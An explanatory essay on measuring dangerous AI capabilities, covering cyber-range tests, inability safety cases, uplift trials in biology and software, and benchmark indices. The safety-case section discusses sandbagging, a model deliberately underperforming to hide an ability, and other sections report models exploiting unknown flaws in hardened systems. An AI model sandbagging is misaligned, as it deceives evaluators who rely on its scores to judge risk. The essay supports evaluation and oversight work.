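Statisticians call this the rule of three. It always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact calculation and is too rough to be much use with fewer than about ten attempts.

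| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

One success is enough to establish that a model can do something, because that claim requires only that its success rate be above zero. No number of failures can show that the rate is exactly zero. Successes and failures are equally informative when estimating how high the rate is. If a model succeeds in all 12 trials, its rate is probably above 78%, and if it fails in all 12, its rate is probably below 22%.

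This matters because an attacker can try again. If a model failed 12 times but had a true success rate of 22%, another 12 runs would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Bringing the upper bound down to 1% would take 300 failures, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run. Failed runs could easily cost more than successful ones if the model kept going until its budget ran out.

Both bounds apply only to the conditions of the test. All 12 runs used the same network, starting position and tools, and varied only in what the model happened to do. Further runs would give a better estimate of the success rate on Zero Energy but could not show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on a different network.

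One success on one network gives a lower bound of $0.05^{1/1}$, or 5%, on the share of similarly hardened networks the model could defeat. Even this bound assumes that AISI picked the network at random from all the similar ones, which it did not. Building two more networks would therefore tell us far more about that share than running the model another hundred times on this one.

The lower bound also holds for the best set-up on the same network, because $p^*$ can't be less than $p(e_0)$, but the upper bound does not. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed 12 times with one set of tools, its success rate with those tools is probably below 22%, but the failures put no upper limit on its success rate with better tools.

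### Successes that others can check

Anyone who accepts the Zero Energy result is trusting AISI's description of the network and of what happened in the runs. Some successes require much less trust, because readers can check the model's output directly.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review, and nobody had yet deployed it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. This took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

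Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts the work by far more than half, from about $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$.

Other cryptographers can check the mathematics of the attack for errors, and the success did not depend on a scoring program or a simulated environment. The model could not have memorised the answer if no one had found it before. HAWK's designers had the strongest motive to find an error, but they withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

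The main uncertainty is who did what. A researcher worked with the model, so strictly speaking this is an existence proof for the pair. Checking the attack does not show how much the model could have done alone.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture depends on even fewer assumptions. A polyhedron is a shape with flat sides, such as a cube, and mathematicians study polyhedra with any number of dimensions. The conjecture held that one can get from any corner to any other along a path in which the number of edges is no more than some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. A disproof has to show that, for every polynomial, some polyhedron needs a longer path. A single polyhedron is not enough, because a larger polynomial might allow for it.

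In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. Optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts discusses the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), as does mathematician Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

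Anyone who still doubts that the conjecture is false would have to believe either that Lean accepts invalid proofs or that the formal statement differs from the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. Others can investigate both possibilities without OpenAI's help by reading the statement and rechecking the proof in Lean.

Selective reporting inflates an average score, but it also does less harm to evidence that a system can do something at all. If a system attempts a thousand open problems and the developer publishes the one proof that works, that proof is still correct. The other 999 attempts matter only for estimating how often the system succeeds and what each success costs.

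Few of the abilities that worry governments produce results as easy to check as a mathematical proof. Evaluators have to judge a model's skill at persuading people or planning a long project from what happens in the world, which requires most of the assumptions that are unnecessary when checking a proof.

### Arguments from inability

A developer that wants to release a model often needs to make the opposite claim, that the model can't do something dangerous. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear energy make such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI and cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Several of them worked at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute.

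Their template is for an inability argument, which tries to show that a system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. It starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test:

1. The developer identifies the ways in which the model might cause harm. In one, for example, the model helps a person without technical training to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
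2. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, and a score below which the model would be of little help.
3. The developer tests the model on those tasks, by itself or with people using it.
4. The developer argues that the test brought out the model's full ability.

Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest route to serious harm. A model that can't help with even the simplest attack is unlikely to be much use for a harder one. This argument is efficient while models are weak, but it no longer works once a model passes the easy tasks, even though the model may still be harmless.

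The last step has to rule out two causes of an artificially low score. One is under-elicitation, when testers don't try hard enough, and the other is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They suggested training the model on examples of successful work, which they expected would make it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability. They noted that this could fail if the examples were poor, and that a hostile government might have better examples than the tester.

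In the template, Goemans and colleagues then openly assume, without evidence, that these two causes cover all the key sources of under-elicitation. Duhem's objection applies here too, since nothing guarantees that the list is complete.

The argument also depends on many separate claims all being true. The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could use probabilities. Suppose an inability argument rests on seven independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The probability that all seven are true is $0.95^7$, or about 70%. If any claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe. Developers can partly compensate by setting the danger threshold well below the level that would concern them.

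*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that safety cases would rely mainly on inability arguments only at first. Once models improved enough to cross the thresholds, developers would have to argue that safeguards or the model's own behaviour kept the risk acceptable.

### When the budget causes the failure

AISI's research in 2026 showed that a test can easily miss an ability if the model's budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models work in, is too small. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. This also limits its test-time compute, the computing power it uses while working on the task rather than during training.

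*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models attempted tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each had a limit of between 5 million and 30 million tokens per task, ten to a thousand times the usual limit. The models could summarise their earlier work when it became too long to process at once, and could submit an answer up to 999 times. In one of the experiment's two versions, they learned whether each answer was right.

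Larger computing budgets substantially improved results in several fields, and newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

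Telling a model whether its answer is correct could make these results unrealistic, because a user with an unsolved problem can't provide that information. This is less of a problem for cyber attacks, because an attacker generally finds out whether an attack has worked. For those tasks, a test that allows only one attempt is probably less realistic than one that gives the model feedback.

The token budget had a large effect on AISI's cyber tests. Models solved about 8% of the shorter tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

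Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit first stops models on the longest tasks, which matter most for judging danger. Because newer models make better use of a large token budget, a low limit can also make progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Zero Energy would have produced a very different result under a tight token limit. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run. A limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its 12 successes into failures, and a limit of 2.5 million would probably have turned all of them into failures. In that case, a tester would have accurately reported that the model never solved the range.

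Plotting the success rate against the compute budget is one way to judge whether a failure is informative. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If it has been flat for some time, more of the same computing would probably not help, and the failure is better evidence of inability. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten a curve. In an earlier study of seven models on two cyber ranges, AISI found no plateau up to 100 million tokens.

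### From ruling out to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows what developers do when an inability argument is no longer convincing. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber attacks, which is below Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

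On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached this level. OpenAI meant that its tests no longer justified saying the model could not do these things; it did not yet claim that the model could. The company tightened security anyway and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

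Acting at this point avoids the risk that proof of a dangerous ability will come from a real attack. But "cannot rule out" gives no probability. A developer could use the same words for a 5% chance and a 60% chance, and someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards would want to know which it was.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. Working with experts, OpenAI then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working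 attacks.

The newly discovered flaws are much better evidence than the perfect benchmark score because, as with HAWK, a model can't have memorised a weakness that nobody had found. They prove that Astra can defeat some hardened systems. It takes further judgement to conclude that it can defeat "many" of them, as the first condition requires.

Irregular also tested Astra and concluded that it could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", and may have given the model different tools and budgets. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't disprove the successes that OpenAI verified on other targets, so they don't contradict the rating. But they are a reason to doubt that Astra would succeed against most well-protected systems.

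Zero Energy, three months later, was closer to the second condition. AISI gave both Astra models a hardened network and a general goal, and they worked out their own strategies. But they skipped the first stage of the attack because of the setup error, so their success in all 23 completed runs does not show that either model can carry out such an attack from start to finish.

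## Randomised trials and the benchmarks they check

Zero Energy measured what a model can do by itself. Governments also worry about people who could do something dangerous with a model's help but not without it. To find out how much the help matters, a tester has to compare two probabilities:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{AI}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no AI}).$$

An uplift trial estimates how well people perform with the model and how well they perform without it. A benchmark score gives neither, because the first depends on the people as well as the model and the second doesn't involve the model.

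### How the design rules out other explanations

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public trial of its kind in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Both groups had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI. The AI group could then use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters.

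The control group greatly changes how the results look. One core task was growing human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Without the second figure, readers might have concluded that a chatbot can replace the mentor.

A control group is useful only if it resembles the group given AI. If participants had chosen their own group, the most confident ones might have picked AI, and the effect of their confidence would have looked like an effect of the models. Random assignment prevents this, even for traits nobody measured. The groups can still differ by chance, but the confidence interval allows for that. An independent statistician assigned the participants using a public source of random numbers, at times fixed in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw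 until they liked the result. But the two groups worked in separate spaces, and randomisation can't rule out an effect of the rooms.

Pre-registration means publicly recording a study's main outcome and planned analysis in advance. Hong and colleagues measured five tasks, the steps within them, the time people took and the number of attempts they made. With that many measures, researchers can usually find one that favours the conclusion they want. But Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome before the participants started, so they couldn't make it a secondary outcome afterwards.

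The trial was also blinded, so the people who assessed the samples and analysed the data did not know who had used AI. This prevents favouritism in the marking and makes late changes less suspicious. After the eight weeks, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because the original was unrealistic with the materials supplied, but they did not yet know which group would benefit. The participants did know which group they were in, which may have affected their effort. By the last week, the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group had become less convinced that it did.

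### How nine completions produce a wide interval

The difference between the completion rates, 5.2% with AI (four of 77 people) and 6.6% without it (five of 76), is −1.4 percentage points. The usual standard error for a difference between two proportions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.052 \times 0.948}{77} + \frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{76}} \approx 0.038.$$

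Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −8.8 to 6.1 points. This formula is rough when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues used a better one and got −9.9 to 6.9 points.

An interval of 17 points may not sound very wide, but 6.9 points would more than double the control group's success rate. The problem is easier to see with the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.79. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately

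$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{77} + \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{76}} \approx 0.65.$$

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small numbers of completions, 4 and 5. The number of participants matters mainly because more participants produce more completions. This approximation gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.8 for the ratio, close to the published 0.24 to 2.62. Ten times as many participants with the same success rates would have narrowed the approximate interval to between 0.53 and 1.18.

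The researchers had not planned for so few completions. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference with the one-sided test they chose, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. Their assumed rates give 72, close to the 75 they aimed for. To detect a doubling from the actual rate of 6.6%, they would have needed about 350 in each group.

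### What the other outcomes add

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The p-value for the success rates was 0.059, so a lead at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. But the researchers tested four tasks as secondary outcomes. If those tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value this low about 22% of the time by chance.

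Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group, so randomisation no longer fully protects against bias. Any bias is probably small, since 64 people in each group stayed.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would happen about once in 180,000 trials. But the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead carries through. The same people also attempted all four tasks, so the effective number of studies is far below 22.

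A better way to combine the outcomes is a statistical model that allows for these connections. The researchers' model assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related but not identical, and that some participants are more able than others. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (There is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval, if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it lacks the protection of pre-registration, although three alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

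The choice between one strong result and many weak ones therefore also arises, on a small scale, within the trial. The main outcome points slightly against AI, while the pooled outcomes modestly favour it. The two results are compatible, since the pooled estimate of 1.32 is well inside the main outcome's interval. The pooled estimate is probably the better guess at the size of the effect, because it uses far more data than the main outcome's nine completions.

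### Did the trial settle the question?

We can reasonably conclude from the result that mid-2025 models gave novices no substantial uplift. The researchers had planned for a gain of 21.6 percentage points, but the top of the interval is 6.9. If models had turned typical novices into competent laboratory workers, the trial would almost certainly have shown it.

The trial was arguably also too small to rule out an effect that matters. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

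The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the actual counts if AI multiplies the success rate by a given factor with their probability if AI makes no difference, using the best-fitting baseline rate in each case. It is 0.39 for a doubling and 0.14 for a tripling. The counts are therefore fairly strong evidence against a tripling, but only modest evidence against a doubling.

Suppose the official from the earlier example gives a doubling a 20% chance and no effect an 80% chance, and will require safeguards if the chance of a doubling is above 10%. The trial lowers that chance to 9%, so the official drops the requirement. But if a single completion had been in the AI group instead of the internet group, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.81. The chance would have fallen only to 17%, and the official would have kept the requirement.

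The trial's conditions differed from those of a real threat. It supplied the equipment and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for someone starting alone. It also barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and a determined person would do both. People with some training may benefit from a model before novices do, because they ask better questions and catch more errors, but there are far more novices than trained biologists.

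The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text, might explain the result. If that were the only obstacle, better models might not help much. In one core task, participants first had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main difficulty.

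Many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones. According to their laboratory notebooks, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%. People who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have matched that rate even with a good plan. Still, a large share of the failures came from planning. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Models that give better advice could prevent many of those failures without improving anyone's laboratory skills.

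### What forecasters had predicted

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median predictions for the core tasks.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
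|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, with the biosecurity experts in between. But the virologists' main mistake was about novices. Their median predictions imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double. By that measure the virologists were nearer to the pooled estimate of 1.32. (With only 17 virologists, this may not mean much.)

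The survey also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A likelihood ratio of two thirds, the same as that of one of the weak studies in the official's example, would produce roughly this drop. The respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

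A small revision seems sensible to me, because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and most ways such an outbreak could happen don't involve a novice with a 2025 chatbot. The forecasters did think a different result would matter, and their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Asking for such estimates in advance is close to the fifth condition for a decisive test, that researchers state beforehand how they will interpret each outcome.

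They did not expect that result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures now look low, because many failures in 2025 came from bad advice that newer models no longer give.

### Other studies of novices

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The trial randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to two groups of five, one with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and the other with only the internet. Participants had about three days for a common procedure with bacteria. Three people with AI and one without it succeeded on the first attempt.

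The AI group had three successes and the control group had one, but if AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group 26% of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck. The second-attempt totals are unclear because the paper reports one more success in the control group, which would make two out of five, but gives the total as three.

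Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend observing closely how people use AI and where they go wrong. They think that people and laboratory conditions vary too much for significance tests to be a sensible goal, and they don't claim to have measured the size of the uplift. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Ten people are enough to discover that kind of problem, but too few to show whether it outweighs the help, which is what an official needs to know.

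The study by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on written and computer tasks, with a ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but it was only partly randomised. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. The sample size was ten, however many questions they answered. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds, did the longer coding tasks with or without AI, and most did only one task.

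These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The age of the models also cannot explain why the laboratory trial found so much less, because participants in both studies used models from the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The remaining explanations mostly concern the tasks. Answering a question requires only a good answer, while laboratory work also requires many other things to go right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed.

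### METR's trials with software developers

It is easier to see how trial results age in software, because METR has run a similar trial twice. Becker and colleagues published the first in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers who knew their projects well listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Randomising tasks instead of people makes each developer their own control, so differences in skill between developers matter much less.

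Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%. Even a careful survey of these developers would have got the direction of the effect wrong, which is a good reason to run trials.

METR repeated the trial with late-2025 models. According to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, the follow-up had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

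Neither estimate excludes a slowdown, but the change between the trials is more informative than either of the second trial's estimates alone. If we treat the two trials as independent, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than chance would usually produce, even though the intervals overlap slightly.

The follow-up also had a serious selection problem. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they did not want to work without AI. Dubach reports that between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks. If AI would halve the time for 50 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and make no difference to the rest, the average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks on which AI helps, the average saving across the remaining 70 is only 14%.

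Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but those are no longer the tasks that people want to know about. Many developers had also started running AI agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on any one task harder to interpret. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models materially speed developers up and that this trial method is now unreliable.

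The first trial was sound, and its result still holds for early-2025 models and experienced developers, but within about a year it was a poor guide to the models people were using. Results that show little benefit tend to age badly because models and their users usually improve. A trial that finds a large benefit should age better, since people can generally get at least as much help from later models, unless safeguards prevent it. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, so they were already becoming outdated when they were published.

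### Using trials to check benchmarks

Trials take too long to run on every model, and benchmarks can't show what people will achieve, so in the post for METR, Righetti proposes combining them. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every new model, while researchers ran a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to find out what the benchmark scores mean for people.

Each trial would supply a benchmark score and a measured uplift for the same models. If uplift rose with the scores over several trials, a developer could use the next model's score as a warning before anyone ran a trial on it. If scores kept rising and uplift did not, people could stop treating the benchmark as a measure of danger.

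This would be slow, since two trials a year would give four points after two years, and a point as uncertain as the Active Site result could fit almost any relationship. The choice of questions matters too. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. A total score that includes many saturated tasks would hardly change between trials, so it would be better to compare uplift with scores on the harder tasks.

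This proposal is the first of five lessons Righetti draws from the trial. The second is that money is not the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. It also took four people more than a year, and Righetti thinks skilled staff, especially for operations, are harder to find than funding. Once the participants are in place, adding another model is fairly cheap.

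The third lesson is that many important threats will be harder to study. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, so Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials of these threats now. The fourth is that trials also have weaknesses and may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. The fifth is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

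The first lesson has an important limit. A developer that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. But developers can't take back published weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a model, so the trial would have to come before such a release.

### Designing the next trial

The Los Alamos team recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since AI can't add much if most people succeed without it. The Active Site trial shows the drawback of this advice. With a success rate near 6%, a jump to 30% would be obvious, but a doubling is very hard to detect. Such tasks are suitable for detecting a large effect, but to measure a modest one, researchers need either several hundred people or outcomes that about half of them achieve.

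Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. The Active Site trial did this only in part, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production. Those who failed the first task therefore provided no data on the second. Letting everyone try each segment would provide more information from the same number of people, although it would be less like doing the whole job.

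Researchers running AI trials can borrow much of their reporting practice from medicine. Hong and colleagues followed the 2025 edition of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials that covers matters such as who dropped out and what changed after the start. A 2020 extension for medical AI adds an item on which version of the system was used. This is harder to report for a trial of chatbots. In the Active Site trial, the AI group gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result is an average over a changing set of models.

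## How many benchmarks are combined into one measure

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most comparisons between AI models rely on benchmarks. Dozens are in regular use, the top-scoring model often differs from one to another, and hardly any model has been tested on all of them. Researchers therefore combine each model's scores into one number. They can do this in several ways, and sometimes the method determines which model ranks first.

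### Averages and ranks

The table gives invented scores for three models on three benchmarks, followed by three ways of combining them.

| Model | General knowledge | Coding | Research mathematics | Average score | Average rank | Average share of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 92% | 50% | 6% | 49.3% | 1.67 | 75% |
| Y | 88% | 58% | 4% | 50.0% | 2.00 | 74% |
| Z | 85% | 47% | 15% | 49.0% | 2.33 | 91% |

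Y has the highest average score, X has the best average rank, and Z has the highest average when each score is first divided by the best score on that benchmark.

The methods mainly differ in how they value Z's lead in mathematics. In the plain average, Z's 15% against X's 6% is a nine-point lead, about the same as Y's lead over X in coding. As a share of the best score, Z's result is two and a half times X's. In the ranking, Z is just one place ahead of X. The table doesn't show which method is right, because that depends on how hard it is to get from 6% to 15%.

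The choice of benchmarks matters as well. Without the coding benchmark, Z has the highest average score, at 50%.

Adding other models to a comparison can change which model has the best average rank, even if the top models' own scores stay the same. Suppose a company releases two weaker models that score 55% and 57% in coding and come last on everything else. X falls from second to fourth in coding, and its average rank worsens to 2.33. Y now leads with 2.00.

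Missing scores cause more trouble than any of this. If X had never taken the mathematics benchmark, its average would be 71% and it would look far better than its rivals. An average is fair only if every model has taken every test, which almost never happens.

Even with complete results, evaluators who take a plain average assume that every question is equally informative about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) point this out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* and argue that evaluators should state such assumptions. They don't think any one theory of ability is strictly better than the others, but some theories do account for the different information that hard and easy tests provide.

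### Item response theory

Item response theory is the usual way to make that allowance. Psychologists developed it for testing people, and many exams that adapt to the candidate use it today. It puts test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty on the same scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to AI, using whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The paper came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In it, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The expected score is

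$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above should score 95%. A benchmark with a steep slope therefore separates models well over a narrow range of capability and hardly at all outside it.

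METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape and measures difficulty as the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Ho and colleagues have no such outside measure and must estimate difficulty from the scores. A model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, so capability and difficulty have to be estimated together. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared errors between the predicted and real scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

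Ho and colleagues' data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the collection of pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

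The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of the same calculation. Epoch AI says the index now uses 41 benchmarks. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 points on the index.

### How models that share no test are linked

The method can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. In this invented example, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

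| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 60% | not taken | 0.41 |
| Second | 80% | 10% | 1.39 |
| Third | 90% | 20% | 2.20 |
| Newest | not taken | 50% | 3.58 |

Rearranging the formula gives a model's capability from its score $s$:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The third model's 90% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of $\ln 9$, or 2.20, and the second model's 80% gives it $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Both models were also tested on the hard benchmark, and only a difficulty of 3.58 and a slope of 1 fit both of their scores there. The newest model scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability equals that difficulty.

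The oldest and newest models can now be compared, and they are 3.18 units apart. The formula also estimates the missing scores. The oldest model would get about 4% on the hard benchmark, and the newest would get about 97% on the easy one.

However, the link is sensitive to small changes in other models' scores. If the second model had scored 5% on the hard benchmark instead of 10%, the estimated slope would almost double and the difficulty would fall to 2.92. The newest model's capability would also be 2.92, and its lead over the third model would shrink by nearly half, from 1.39 to 0.72.

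Real estimates are steadier because many models link each pair of benchmarks, so no single result has as much influence. Where there are few links, a single result can again have a large influence. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect these benchmarks to the public data.

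### What the index does well

An index should be less noisy than a single benchmark, and some evidence suggests this one is. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Only 18 individual benchmarks had enough results for the same test, and the median benchmark explained 62%. A few did better than the index, but on at most 13 models each.

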